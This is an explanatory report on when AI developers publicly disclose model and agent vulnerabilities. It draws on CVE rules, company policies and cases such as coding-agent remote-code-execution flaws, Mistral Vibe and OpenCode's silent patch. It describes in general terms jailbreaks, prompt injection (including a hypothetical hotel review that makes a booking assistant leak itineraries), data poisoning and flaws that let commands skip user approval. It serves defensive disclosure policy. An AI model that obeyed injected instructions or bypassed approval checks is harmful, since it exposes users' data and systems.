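# Public disclosure of AI model vulnerabilities: when users must act and when a flaw has been exploited

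## What is a vulnerability in an AI model, and who can be told about it?

A vulnerability, or flaw, in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a weakness in a model or the software around it that can cause harm or that someone can use to cause harm. Developers find flaws themselves or hear of them from outside researchers, and then have to decide whom to tell. Under one rule, the developer makes a flaw public if users must do something about it, such as installing an update, or if someone has maliciously exploited it in a way that affected users. Otherwise, the developer tells only chosen parties.

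Some flaws in coding agents, programs that use a model to write and run code, require users to act. *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that researchers at AIR found a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI that could give an attacker the same access to a company's systems as the employee running the agent. Anthropic and OpenAI released fixed versions, and updating is the only complete fix. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot by mid-September 2026, and Google retired Gemini CLI without fixing it, so people who still have Gemini CLI installed can protect themselves only by giving it up. Users need to know about a flaw before they can take these steps. *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the makers of OpenCode, another coding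 agent, chose to fix a critical flaw without announcing it, and that researchers at Pillar Security warned this left people on vulnerable versions unaware of the risk.

For example, a thief could exploit a flaw in a hosted chatbot, which runs on the provider's computers and is used over the internet, to copy customers' private conversations. The provider could repair the flaw on its own machines within the hour, leaving customers nothing to install, but it would still have to disclose the flaw publicly because someone had already exploited it. If a researcher had reported the same flaw before anyone exploited it, and customers had nothing to do, neither condition for public disclosure would hold.

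### What counts as a vulnerability

The UK government took a wide view of the word in guidance for the leading AI companies, published just before its AI Safety Summit. UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) covers safety problems as well as security problems, and suggests that companies accept reports of eight classes of flaw:

- Jailbreaks: inputs that make a model produce what its developer built safeguards to block.
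- Prompt injection: instructions hidden in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, which make it act against its user's wishes.
- Privacy attacks: ways of extracting private information from a model, for instance from its training data or from other people's conversations.
- Unaddressed misuse opportunities: harmful uses of a model's capabilities that the developer has not yet dealt with.
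- Controllability problems, or misalignment: the model applies its capabilities in ways that diverge substantially from what users want.
- Poisoning: someone has tampered with the training data to degrade the model's performance.
- Bias and discrimination against people with legally protected characteristics.
- Performance problems: the model is not good enough for the job, as when a healthcare chatbot gives wrong information and patients come to harm.

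Misalignment, bias and poor performance can cause harm without an attacker. The decision to publish such a flaw will therefore usually depend on whether users need to act, for example to stop relying on a healthcare chatbot, rather than on whether anyone has exploited it.

Security professionals define a vulnerability more narrowly. The CVE Program runs the public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, and its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) count a weakness as a vulnerability if someone can exploit it to cause "a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". Discrimination by a chatbot falls outside that definition. To cover such cases, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, proposed the term "flaw" for any unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. Longpre, Zhu and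 colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, also treat "flaw" as the broadest term and use "incident" only for an event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy. The broad sense is the useful one for the disclosure rule, and "flaw" and "vulnerability" can be used interchangeably. The difference between a flaw and an incident still matters, because the exploitation condition applies only after an incident.

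### Flaws in the model and flaws in the software around it

A model is a very large set of trained parameters. Many of the flaws that researchers report are in the ordinary software around it, which feeds it text, gives it tools and carries out its commands. At the Black Hat conference in 2026, the company Novee Security presented three flaws in Claude Code and one each in Gemini CLI and Codex. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性 認証情報窃取などの恐れ* (2026), all five were in this surrounding software, and the vendors had fixed them before Novee published. A working group of the CVE Board, which oversees the CVE catalogue, came to the similar view that most issues arise in the applications of models while it was drafting a playbook for companies that release AI products.

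The chipmaker NVIDIA, which also publishes models, goes further in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, which compares a model to a database. If a website passes hostile queries to a database that works as designed, the website is at fault. NVIDIA argues that a model answering a hostile prompt is likewise doing what its training equipped it to do, and that users would learn only from a catalogue entry that models are open to a known family of attacks. NVIDIA makes one exception, for deliberately poisoned training data, because the result is a particular compromised file that people can identify and remove.

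That is a reasonable argument about catalogue numbers, but it does not settle who should be told about a flaw. A jailbreak that gets weapons instructions from a model is dangerous whether or not it has a number. Prompt injection is also hard to place on either side of NVIDIA's line. Language models treat all instructions as legitimate and often cannot identify malicious ones, according to CIRCL's *CWE 1427*, a copy of a standard catalogue entry on this weakness. The model confuses the instructions, but the damage depends on what the application lets the model do.

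Developers sometimes disagree about whether a flaw exists. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools left developers* describes a case in which the security firm Wiz reported the same problem in six coding assistants. Amazon, Cursor and Google rated it critical or high in severity and fixed it. Anthropic rejected the report, arguing that the user had chosen to trust the folder and had approved the change, although current versions of Claude Code handle the situation differently. A company that takes Anthropic's position never applies the two conditions, because it believes it has no flaw to disclose.

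### Why a model flaw is unlike a coding error

A coding error is usually in a specific line that a programmer can correct, and every copy with the correction is safe from that error. A model's behaviour is shaped by training data rather than written line by line, so a flaw in it often has no comparable line to correct.

Whether a model has a flaw can be a matter of degree. Cattell and colleagues use the example of a spam filter, which everyone expects to miss some messages. The vendor learns almost nothing from a report of one missed message, and even thousands of misses may call for no more than new training data. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easy, repeatable way past the filter. Only a statistical threshold separates a single mistake from a flaw, and reporter and vendor can disagree in good faith about where it lies. A vendor can also use that threshold to dismiss a real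 flaw, by insisting that the system performs within its normal error rate.

Model flaws are also hard to reproduce. Cattell and colleagues point out that users of a hosted model generally cannot see which version they are using, and that once the provider has changed the model, nobody outside can demonstrate the old behaviour. Lohn and Hoffman (2022) note in *Securing AI* that when models adapt to their users, a flaw in one person's copy may be absent from another's, even though both came from the same base model.

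Finally, repairs are often partial. Lohn and Hoffman cite a competition to make image classifiers resist deliberately altered pictures. The winning entry needed additional training on more than a billion images, its accuracy fell from 79 to 62 percent, and it still misclassified altered pictures more than half the time. They also report that OpenAI left a known bug in GPT-3 because retraining would have cost an estimated $4.6 million.

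Those examples are old, and the evidence on jailbreaks has since become more mixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They dispute Google's position that such fixes need long-term work across disciplines. Yet they also report that, in research by one of them, two of four leading models had tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which defeat safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, so fixing one jailbreak is evidently much easier than fixing them all.

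### Who can hear of a flaw, and in how much detail

The narrowest option is to tell only the developer, who can usually do the most about the flaw. But reaching the developer is not always simple. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that many researchers did not know which systems existed or which applied to their case. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete way to report jailbreaks.

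The finder can also tell other laboratories, because one jailbreak may work on several companies' models. Recipients do not pass reports on by default, so the finder has to notify each company separately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an agreement that lets members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share such information.

Government is a third possible recipient. The UK government recommends having channels for reporting to the relevant authorities, law enforcement and other affected organisations, particularly where telling everyone might increase the risk of harm.

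Affected users can also be told. A provider that knows its customers can write to them without a public announcement. This works for a business service with a contract list, but not for software that anyone can download anonymously. Lohn and Hoffman wanted users much higher in the order. They reasoned that when the vendor cannot fully repair a model, the people running it carry the risk and have to decide how to limit it. The public is the widest audience and includes would-be attackers.

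A developer also chooses how much to tell each of these audiences. It can reveal only that a flaw exists, or it can also name the affected products and versions so that users can check their machines. It can go further and explain the technical cause, which lets other developers look for the same mistake in their own systems. The most it can release is a working exploit, a demonstration that others can run. For example, it can give another developer the exploit while telling the public nothing, or only that a flaw exists.

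Opinion on publishing exploits has shifted as models have become more capable. Lohn and Hoffman favoured releasing more of them, since attacks on machine-learning systems in 2022 were brittle and served mostly as warnings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, writing after reports that Russian cybercriminals had used jailbreaks, would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential and let researchers describe their work in general terms once a fix is in place or a set period has passed. Too little detail is a problem even in private reports. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, and how and from where the reporter accessed it, but most reporting forms collect only the model's name.

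### Coordinated disclosure, advisories and CVE records

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the practice of reporting a flaw privately to the party that can fix it, and publishing only after it is fixed or an agreed period has passed. This delay, called an embargo, gives the vendor time to fix the flaw before publication, and the vendor has a reason to act because the flaw may be made public. Embargoes traditionally lasted a few months, during which researchers could still warn affected parties privately. If a flaw affects several vendors, a coordinator can manage the process, as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done since 1988. Terms vary. Under its *Responsible disclosure policy*, HiddenLayer, a firm that looks for flaws in other companies' AI products, allows a vendor 30 extra days if a patch is nearly ready and may publish sooner if attackers are already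 using a serious flaw.

A security advisory is the developer's public notice to its users, which names the flaw and the affected versions and explains what to do. For example, Amazon's statement on the problem Wiz found in its coding assistant says that version 1.69.0 of a component contains the fix, that most installations update themselves, and that customers whose networks block automatic updates should upgrade the plugin. Vendors that issue their own CVE numbers must post such information where anyone can read it without registering or logging in.

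A CVE record is an entry in the public catalogue with a unique number, which lets a vendor, a researcher and a hospital's IT department confirm they mean the same flaw. Authorised organisations, many of them software vendors, assign the numbers and write the records. Each record must name at least one product that is or may be affected, describe the flaw in prose, give its type or cause where known, and link to a public source. It should also identify the repaired versions, but it doesn't require a working exploit. The organisation that assigned a number must withdraw it if nobody ever makes the flaw public, so a CVE record cannot be used to tell only a limited group about a flaw. Under the CVE Program's rules, an organisation cannot refuse a number solely because a product uses AI or runs in the cloud. Records that concern only hosted services carry a special tag.

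### Three meanings of "must"

In the disclosure rule, saying that users "must" do something means only that nobody else can do it for them. The word is more ambiguous in statements that a developer "must" publish.

Sometimes a duty comes from the company's own policy. The company can rewrite the policy, but the policy can still bind outsiders. OpenAI and Anthropic require researchers in their private bounty programmes for jailbreaks to sign non-disclosure agreements. A researcher who signs has a contractual duty to stay silent unless the company consents, but the company takes on no matching duty to publish.

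A professional norm applies more widely but is enforced more weakly. The CVE Program recommends (SHOULD) but does not require (MUST) that its members publicly disclose a flaw that could cause significant harm or that requires others to act or assess their risk. Membership is voluntary, and the heaviest penalty in the rules is losing the authority to assign CVE numbers. The UK guidance is weaker still, because the government presented it as a menu of practices and mandated none.

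A legal duty binds a developer whether or not it has agreed to it. Cattell and colleagues note, for example, that the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act obliges software manufacturers to adopt a process for coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A duty to have a process for receiving and handling reports is different from a duty to publish any particular flaw, and a developer can meet a duty to inform a regulator without telling any users.

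## Where does the rule come from, and do AI companies follow it?

No AI company appears to have adopted the two conditions together as a written policy. The rule is better understood as a loose summary of practice. In 2023, six leading developers told the UK government how they handle vulnerabilities. Amazon, Microsoft and Google DeepMind described some kind of public notice, but their terms differ from the rule and leave them more discretion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta wrote about receiving reports or sharing information with other developers, and gave no criteria for telling the public.

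### How the two conditions arose

The first condition reflects how software companies repair products that run on their customers' computers. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) describes the usual sequence. An outside researcher reports a suspected flaw to the Microsoft Security Response Center. If the centre confirms the flaw, its staff work with the researcher and the product team to develop, test and release a repair, often a software update. Microsoft rates the severity of its security updates from Low to Critical, which helps customers decide which to install first. It also publishes information about the flaw and credits the finder. Publication is part of the repair because customers have little reason to install an update quickly unless they know it fixes a serious flaw.

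The CVE Program's recommendation to its members is broader than the first condition because it applies even when users have nothing to install. After a vendor fixes a flaw, for example, a hospital may still need to find out whether the flaw exposed its records.

A provider can fix a hosted model without publishing a notice, because the model runs on the provider's own computers and every customer gets the fix automatically. If the only purpose of a notice is to make people install something, the provider has no reason to write one. The first condition, that users must act, turns this reasoning into a rule.

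The second condition concerns what has already happened to users, which companies tend to treat separately from vulnerabilities. Google's report (2025) for an OECD scheme that monitors how companies apply a G7 code of conduct on advanced AI shows this division. Asked how it shares information about vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse with others, Google pointed mainly to its agreement with fellow members of the Frontier Model Forum. Asked whether it reports incidents publicly, Google answered yes, and gave as examples a blog post about AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, and the status page for its cloud services. So Google publishes some incidents but shares vulnerabilities mainly in private. The second condition is narrower than Google's answer on publishing incidents, because it is limited to those that an attacker caused.

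### What the companies told the UK government

The UK government asked leading AI companies for their safety policies before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* names the six that published theirs: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta.

Amazon reproduced the government's questions in its answer. The government asked how a company encourages people to report vulnerabilities, how it fixes them, and how it shares information about them. It did not ask when the company would tell its users. It also asked what information companies share, with whom and for what purpose, and mentioned people who use or build on a model among the possible recipients. Companies could therefore have stated a rule on publication, but the government had not directly asked for one.

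Several of the companies had already made voluntary commitments with the same emphasis at the White House in July 2023. Meta's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) quotes two that concern vulnerabilities. One is to offer bounties or prizes that encourage outsiders to report weaknesses, and the other is to share information among companies and governments, but neither mentions telling the public.

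According to Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, coordinates notice of a validated flaw to all affected customers "if applicable", and issues a public Security Bulletin for any significant issue. Amazon did not say what makes an issue significant. Suppose a flaw in a hosted model affects forty business customers, and Amazon repairs it on its own servers before any attacker finds it. The disclosure rule would let Amazon keep the flaw from the public. Under Amazon's policy, the forty customers would normally hear of it, and so would the public if Amazon considered it significant.

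Microsoft's commitment looks broader because it makes no exception for flaws the company has repaired on its own servers. Microsoft says it releases information about confirmed flaws "in a way that minimizes risk to users", but that phrase gives it a lot of discretion over timing and detail. A company could cite risk to users to justify a long delay, or a notice so brief that it tells customers almost nothing.

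Microsoft's procedure also begins with a report from outside the company. For incidents and patterns of misuse, including those its own testers find, Microsoft described containing the problem, improving the product and adding safeguards, but did not mention notifying the public. This is a large gap because employees who find a flaw usually can't publish it if the company does nothing, as an outside researcher could. The disclosure rule applies equally to flaws found by employees and by outside researchers.

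According to Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), Google issues notices about vulnerabilities in its services through the CVE system "where appropriate". The reference to services suggests that Google did not reserve CVE notices for software that customers install. Google DeepMind gave no examples of an appropriate case, so an outsider could not use the statement to show that Google had wrongly kept a flaw quiet. It wrote that the AI community was still discussing what information to share with whom, and that some information might be better shared inside a company or with product developers. It also recommended that developers contribute to a public database of problems that users encounter, such as the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,000 reported incidents.

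The remaining answers contain no test for public disclosure. OpenAI (2023) described its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and a planned way for laboratories to tell each other confidentially about significant risks. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* likewise proposed a process for developers to disclose risks and remedies to one another. Anthropic called this an experiment, because nobody yet knew what good practice was, and promised to share what it learned with governments and other laboratories.

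Meta listed the ways to send it reports about Llama 2: the model's page on a code-sharing site, a feedback form for risky outputs, a bug bounty and an email address for misuse. It did not say how it would tell users about flaws. This omission matters more for Meta than for a company that only hosts its models, because people download Llama 2 and run their own copies, which Meta cannot repair remotely. If the model had a serious flaw, users would have to be told about it so that they could download a corrected version or strengthen their own safeguards.

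### Severity is a different test

Amazon's reference to significant issues points to the main difference between these policies and the disclosure rule. A company that publishes according to severity considers how much harm a flaw could do, whereas the rule's first condition depends on whether users need to act. A provider can repair a critical flaw in a hosted model without help from its customers, while a minor flaw in a desktop program can require every user to install an update.

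The table applies the companies' 2023 statements to those two cases.

| Policy | Minor flaw that users must patch | Serious flaw repaired on the provider's servers and never exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rule | Publish | No need to publish |
| Amazon | Tell affected customers; no bulletin required | Publish a bulletin if the issue is significant |
| Microsoft | Publish, if an outsider reported it and Microsoft confirmed it | Publish, on the same terms |
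| Google DeepMind | Publish "where appropriate" | Publish "where appropriate" |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta | No test stated | No test stated |

In August 2023, Microsoft published a classification of flaws in AI products, called its AI bug bar, to supplement its existing scheme for ordinary software. Its security centre uses the classification to sort incoming reports and set their severity, and Microsoft also considers how easily someone could exploit the flaw. One category, inference manipulation, covers flaws that let someone manipulate a model's response to an individual request without altering the model itself.

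Another category covers flaws that let someone extract information from a model, such as the hidden instructions its developer gave it or what another user typed. An attacker often gets only a guess, so Microsoft (2023) counts such a flaw only if the attacker can be sufficiently confident that the information is accurate. A method that produces plausible but mostly wrong guesses about other people's conversations would not count. If a flaw does count, its severity depends on how sensitive the information is.

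Microsoft says its severity ratings help it decide which flaws to repair first. They don't establish whether users must act or whether a flaw has been exploited, which are the two conditions in the disclosure rule. A rating may reflect how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw, but the second condition is met only if an attacker has done so. A flaw could be easy to exploit and very damaging, yet meet neither condition because Microsoft repaired it before anyone exploited it and users didn't have to do anything.

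The severity test is better at informing the public about close calls, but the disclosure rule is better at reaching users who need to act on a minor flaw. The rule is also easier for outsiders to check, because whether users had to install an update is a fairly plain fact, while the company decides what counts as "significant".

### Weaknesses that companies publish anyway

Developers already publish many weaknesses that meet neither condition, in the documents that accompany a new model. OpenAI calls these system cards and says they are meant to inform readers about the main factors that affect a system's behaviour. Amazon's equivalent, the AI Service Card, includes a system's limitations.

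Some of this material is quite frank. OpenAI reported that outside testers found GPT-4 could write realistic messages to trick a particular person if given enough background on them. It also reported that the model sometimes cut several hours from research on dangerous weapons, compared with ordinary search tools, without losing accuracy. OpenAI published these findings in general terms even though they came from tests rather than attacks and ordinary users had nothing to install.

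Other warnings do call for user action. Microsoft publishes an FAQ about GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant, that covers the security limitations of the code Copilot writes. A programmer who reads the FAQ should review that code before using it. Google put a permanent notice below the input box of Bard, its chatbot at the time, warning that answers might be inaccurate or offensive.

Unlike a security advisory, a standing warning of this kind describes a general tendency that the developer expects to persist, without identifying a faulty version or a fix. It suits weaknesses like hallucination, where a model states falsehoods as fact, because no update will remove them. The disclosure rule therefore matters most for specific flaws found after release, when the documents have already been published. A developer could also misuse the distinction by warning only that a model "may be vulnerable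 to prompt injection" when customers need to know that one particular connection to their email is currently unsafe.

### When two companies share a product

Policies that each company writes for its own products work less well when one company builds on another's model. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat ran on several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4. Microsoft advised the government to read its response together with OpenAI's for a full account of how the two companies developed and deployed those models. Microsoft's response committed to publishing confirmed flaws in its own products, but OpenAI's gave no criteria for when it would publish flaws in the underlying model. Other businesses that built on GPT-4 would have depended on OpenAI to warn them of such flaws.

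Amazon has a similar arrangement with many more partners. Its Bedrock service offers models from several developers, including Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2. Amazon said it keeps the information it receives confidential and shares it with another company only if it affects that company's product. A researcher who told Amazon about a flaw in Claude could therefore expect Amazon to inform Anthropic. Users might then hear about it from Anthropic, which did not say in its 2023 answer whether it would tell them, or from Amazon, if it considered its own customers affected.

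OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a set of answers for the OECD's reporting scheme, includes unclear responsibilities among the risks that arise when third parties use the company's technology or build it into their own products. The disclosure rule also leaves responsibility unclear, because it requires "the developer" to publish without specifying which one. A workable version would probably give the duty to whichever company supplies the update or deals directly with the users, because that company knows best what they need to do.

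### Rules for researchers are a separate matter

Companies say far more about what outside researchers may do than about what the companies themselves will do. Both are called disclosure policy, so they are easy to confuse. A typical policy sets out how researchers should report a flaw, which kinds of flaw qualify and when researchers may talk about it. Even a clear and generous policy of this kind can leave the company free to disclose nothing itself.

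*Abuse risks are often inherent to product features* (Piao, 2026) examines AI vendors' bug bounty and disclosure policies. It divides the policies into fifteen elements, including contact channels, rules on submitting and disclosing flaws, rewards, prohibited actions and safe harbour (a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules). It also sorts flaws into types, from ordinary security problems such as faulty authentication to AI-specific ones such as jailbreaking, data poisoning and hallucination. Most of the elements concern the researcher's conduct or what the researcher receives in return, and none is labelled as a duty on the vendor to warn its users.

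Piao's distinction between eligible and ineligible vulnerabilities also affects publication. If a vendor's policy excludes jailbreaks or hallucinations, a report about one may never enter the process that leads to a repair and a notice. The vendor can then truthfully say that it publishes the flaws it confirms, even though it declined to consider the others.

Bounties bring in reports, and AI companies offer them. In 2023 OpenAI paid from $200 for minor findings to $20,000 for exceptional ones. Microsoft's new AI bounty went up to $15,000, while its bounties for cloud products reached $100,000 and those for platforms $250,000. Google has run a bounty programme for its web properties since November 2010 and later changed the rules to encourage reports about its AI products.

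A company can also accept many kinds of reports that it has no way to publish. Google DeepMind suggested that bounties could cover biased or misaligned behaviour, models helping with highly dangerous tasks, new jailbreak prompts, and security flaws that expose private data. But the only public notice it mentioned for specific vulnerabilities was the CVE system, which does not cover discrimination by a model. A company whose bounty accepted reports of bias would need another way to tell the public about them.

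OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* identifies the company as one of the organisations authorised to assign CVE numbers, with its own policy on assigning them. The CVE Program's recommendation on public disclosure therefore also applies to OpenAI, although the company's 2023 response did not mention it. The recommendation is not binding, and it fits flaws in OpenAI's software much better than jailbreaks of its models.

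### How far practice matches the rule

Amazon's notice about the flaw that Wiz found in Amazon's coding assistant fits the disclosure rule well. Some customers had to upgrade a plugin themselves, and Amazon told everyone which version contained the fix. But Amazon had also rated the flaw as serious, so its own test of significance would have led it to disclose the flaw anyway. The case therefore doesn't show that Amazon follows the disclosure rule.

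OpenCode's makers clearly breached the first condition when they fixed a critical flaw without announcing it, although people on old versions had to update. The rule mainly summarises the practice of large companies with established security teams, and a smaller project may not have the same habit.

OpenAI has gone further than the second condition would require. It published an account of flaws that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in one of its agents, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker could have taken control of the systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because of the product's other protections. Its researchers then got past those protections by combining the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked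 about half the time.

The attack that OpenAI described would not have triggered the second condition, because it was part of a government test rather than malicious exploitation. OpenAI's decision to publish it suggests that the company sees some value in telling the public about a serious flaw that friendly testers found first. But the company also had another reason to publish, since the account shows its cooperation with government in a good light. One voluntary publication is weak evidence that OpenAI would disclose an embarrassing flaw that its own staff had found.

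The case also shows that a severity test and the disclosure rule can lead to different decisions during a single investigation. When CAISI discovered that the flaws were exploitable after all, their severity rose sharply, so a company that publishes significant issues would have had to reconsider whether to publish. The discovery would not have changed the decision under the disclosure rule, because it neither required users to act nor meant that an attacker had harmed them.

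Developers do not always control whether a flaw becomes public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that an alleged jailbreak, limited to cyberattack requests, led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. Customers who lose a service will want to know why, whatever the developer's disclosure policy.

It is hard to tell how often companies follow the rule, because almost all the evidence comes from flaws that became public. Outsiders see nothing if a provider repairs a hosted model and correctly decides that neither condition applies, or if attackers exploited the flaw and the provider missed the attack or kept quiet. Outsiders learned of OpenCode's silent fix because researchers at Pillar Security drew attention to it. People could also compare the OpenCode versions on their own machines, but users of a hosted model have no earlier version to compare.

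## When must users act on a flaw?

Users must act when the developer cannot finish the repair alone, which depends mainly on who controls the copy of the model or software they are using. The developer can correct a hosted copy for everyone at once, but if the copy runs on a user's laptop or a customer's server, the developer can only offer a corrected version, which someone else has to install. Users may need to act even after a complete repair, because the flaw may already have given them wrong answers, exposed their passwords or left gaps in their records.

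### Who can repair the flaw

A hosted chatbot is the simplest case, because the provider can fix the flaw on its own servers and users have nothing to install. If users need to do something else, such as change a password, the provider can write to everyone with an account. It has no address for people who used the chatbot without logging in, so it can reach them only through a public notice or a message in the chatbot.

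Customers who run their own copy of a chatbot may have to act on a flaw when other users don't. In March, the French developer Mistral AI (2026) published an advisory about a high-severity flaw in the software behind its chatbot, Le Chat. The flaw could let a malicious user reach resources that should have been off limits. Mistral urged on-premises customers, who run the software on their own machines, to install its security patches. People who used Le Chat on Mistral's website had nothing to install.

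Businesses often connect their own software to a hosted model through a programming interface (API). Many providers let these customers stay on a fixed version of the model so that their products do not suddenly behave differently. The provider can still repair the software around the model, such as a filter that checks every request, without customers having to do anything. But if the repair exists only in a newer version of the model, customers on the old version remain exposed until they switch, and they may hesitate because they have to test their products again. The provider can see which accounts use the old version, so it can privately notify every business that needs to switch. It can also set a date for withdrawing the old version.

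When a coding agent is installed on users' machines, the developer writes the fix, but each user has to install it. If the program is free to download, only a public notice can reach every user. The notice also reaches IT departments, which may need to look for copies that employees installed without asking.

Open-weight models, such as Llama 2, are harder still because the developer cannot repair the copies people already have. Some of those people will have modified their copies, and hosting companies may be running the old model for customers who never downloaded it. Nobody has a complete list of who runs a copy, so the notice has to be public.

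A public notice about an open-weight model helps only people who want the fix. Someone who uses the model to plan cyberattacks will ignore the notice and keep the old copy, because the new one refuses such requests. The first condition therefore suits flaws that endanger the person running the model, such as a tendency to leak private data, much better than it suits jailbreaks, which mostly endanger other people.

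People who download models also depend on the software that loads them. HiddenLayer's *AI Security Advisory* lists a September 2026 flaw in MLflow, a tool for managing models. The flaw lets a malicious model file run code on the computer that opens it. Developers of honest models can't prevent this, so users have to protect themselves by patching MLflow or refusing files from people they don't trust.

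When one company builds a product on another's model, each may control part of the repair. Suppose a travel agency's booking assistant uses another developer's model, and instructions hidden in a hotel review make the assistant reveal customers' itineraries. The developer could train the model to resist such instructions, and the agency could stop the assistant from opening itineraries while it reads reviews. The developer can warn the agency privately if the agency has an account, but only the agency can warn the travellers. If the model is open-weight, the developer may not know the agency exists. The first condition works here only if "users" includes businesses that build on a model, because they often must act.

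### When programs update themselves

Many installed programs download their own updates, so most users of a faulty version may get the correction without doing anything. Others still have to act. Companies block automatic updates, as some of Amazon's coding-assistant customers did, and programmers often keep a project on a version they have tested. A program left running may need a restart before the correction takes effect. The developer usually has no private way to reach these users.

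A developer could reasonably wait a day or two before publishing the flaw so that an automatic update can reach most machines. But during that delay, people who don't receive the update remain exposed without knowing it, while attackers can already study the new version.

Automatic updates can also install malicious code. According to GitLab's *GHSA-jgg6-4rpr-wfh7* (2026), a self-spreading malicious program published compromised versions of Mistral's client packages, which developers use to connect their software to Mistral's models. They were available for about three hours on the night of 11 May 2026. A project set to fetch the newest version automatically could have installed one during that time, while one that stayed on an older version would have been safe.

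### A notice for an installed agent: Mistral Vibe

Vibe is Mistral's coding agent, which people install on their own machines. OSV's *CVE-2026-67623* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source software flaws, describes a flaw in Vibe versions before 2.23.3. An attacker could tamper with a repository (a shared folder of code) so that Vibe would run the attacker's commands. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-67623* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, adds that this could happen when someone ran any Vibe command inside the repository, and that the attacker's commands would run with the victim's full privileges. The flaw scored 8.6 out of 10 for severity.

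The entries appeared on 5 August 2026. Users mainly had to check their version of Vibe and, if it was older than 2.23.3, update to 2.23.3 or later. The description also implied that, until they updated, they should avoid using Vibe in repositories from people they didn't trust. Anyone who had already opened a suspicious repository had more to do, because updating does not undo commands that have already run.

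Some users also had to wait for a third party. NixOS, a version of Linux, distributes its own package of Vibe, and its security tracker names the package's maintainers. Anyone who installs Vibe through NixOS gets the corrected version only after those maintainers adopt it. Mistral could write to them privately, but it has no list of everyone who has copied or repackaged the program.

On 11 September 2026, HiddenLayer listed six more flaws in Vibe. Most let a command bypass the check for whether it needs the user's approval, and some let Vibe read or change files outside the project it was working on. The list describes each flaw in a sentence but does not give a corrected version. The descriptions are enough to help users decide whether to leave the agent working unsupervised, but they can't tell from the list whether their own copy is safe.

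### Why secrecy fades once a patch ships

Fixing a flaw in an installed program without announcing it, as OpenCode's makers did, doesn't reliably protect users, because the patch reveals the flaw. Anyone with the old and new versions can compare them and see what changed. If the new version has an extra check on some kind of input, the old version probably mishandled that input, and an attacker can look for people who still have the old version.

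Open-source projects make the comparison especially easy because they publish each change to their code. The NixOS entry for the Vibe flaw links to the change that fixed it and to the researcher's disclosure, which it labels "exploit".

Outsiders cannot make this comparison after a server-side fix, so the provider can keep the flaw secret for longer. Open-weight models fall between these two cases. Their parameters are long lists of numbers, and a changed number does not point to a flaw as a changed line of code does. But anyone can give both versions the same prompts and look for prompts that only the old version answers.

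AI has made it faster to turn a patch into an attack, at least for experts. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports a test by Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare. Anand used a language model to help him work out an attack from the code changed in recent security patches for React, a widely used tool for building websites. He had a working exploit in 30 minutes, where experienced specialists used to need days. This is one researcher's account of one success, with software whose code is public, and Anand has more than a decade of experience. A beginner might take much longer, and so might an expert who has only the finished program.

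Figures for actual attacks are more mixed. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* covers known exploited flaws in all kinds of software. The median time from the publication of a CVE record to the first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the share of flaws exploited on or before the day of publication also fell, from 28.93 to 23.43 percent. The number exploited within 31 days held steady at about 200.

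VulnCheck did not find the large rise in early attacks that we would expect if attackers were routinely building exploits within an hour of a patch. However, the shorter median suggests that users have less time to update than a year earlier. It does not show how much of the change is due to AI, and it leaves out attacks that nobody noticed.

Even so, the evidence favours telling users about a flaw as soon as the patch is out. If the developer says nothing, users have no reason to install the patch quickly, and the developer cannot count on attackers needing weeks to find the flaw. The case for publishing a working exploit on the same day is much weaker, because users do not need one to install an update and it would save attackers even the half hour Anand needed.

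### Why a notice may not be enough: Flowise

Flowise is an open-source tool that businesses use to build chatbots and agents, often on their own servers. NVD's *CVE-2025-59528* (2025), a US government database entry, describes a flaw that could let someone run their own code on a Flowise server, and lists version 3.0.6 as the fix. The flaw had the maximum severity score of 10. NVD received the record on 22 September 2025, and Flowise's makers released the corrected version and an advisory the same month, so they had met the first condition.

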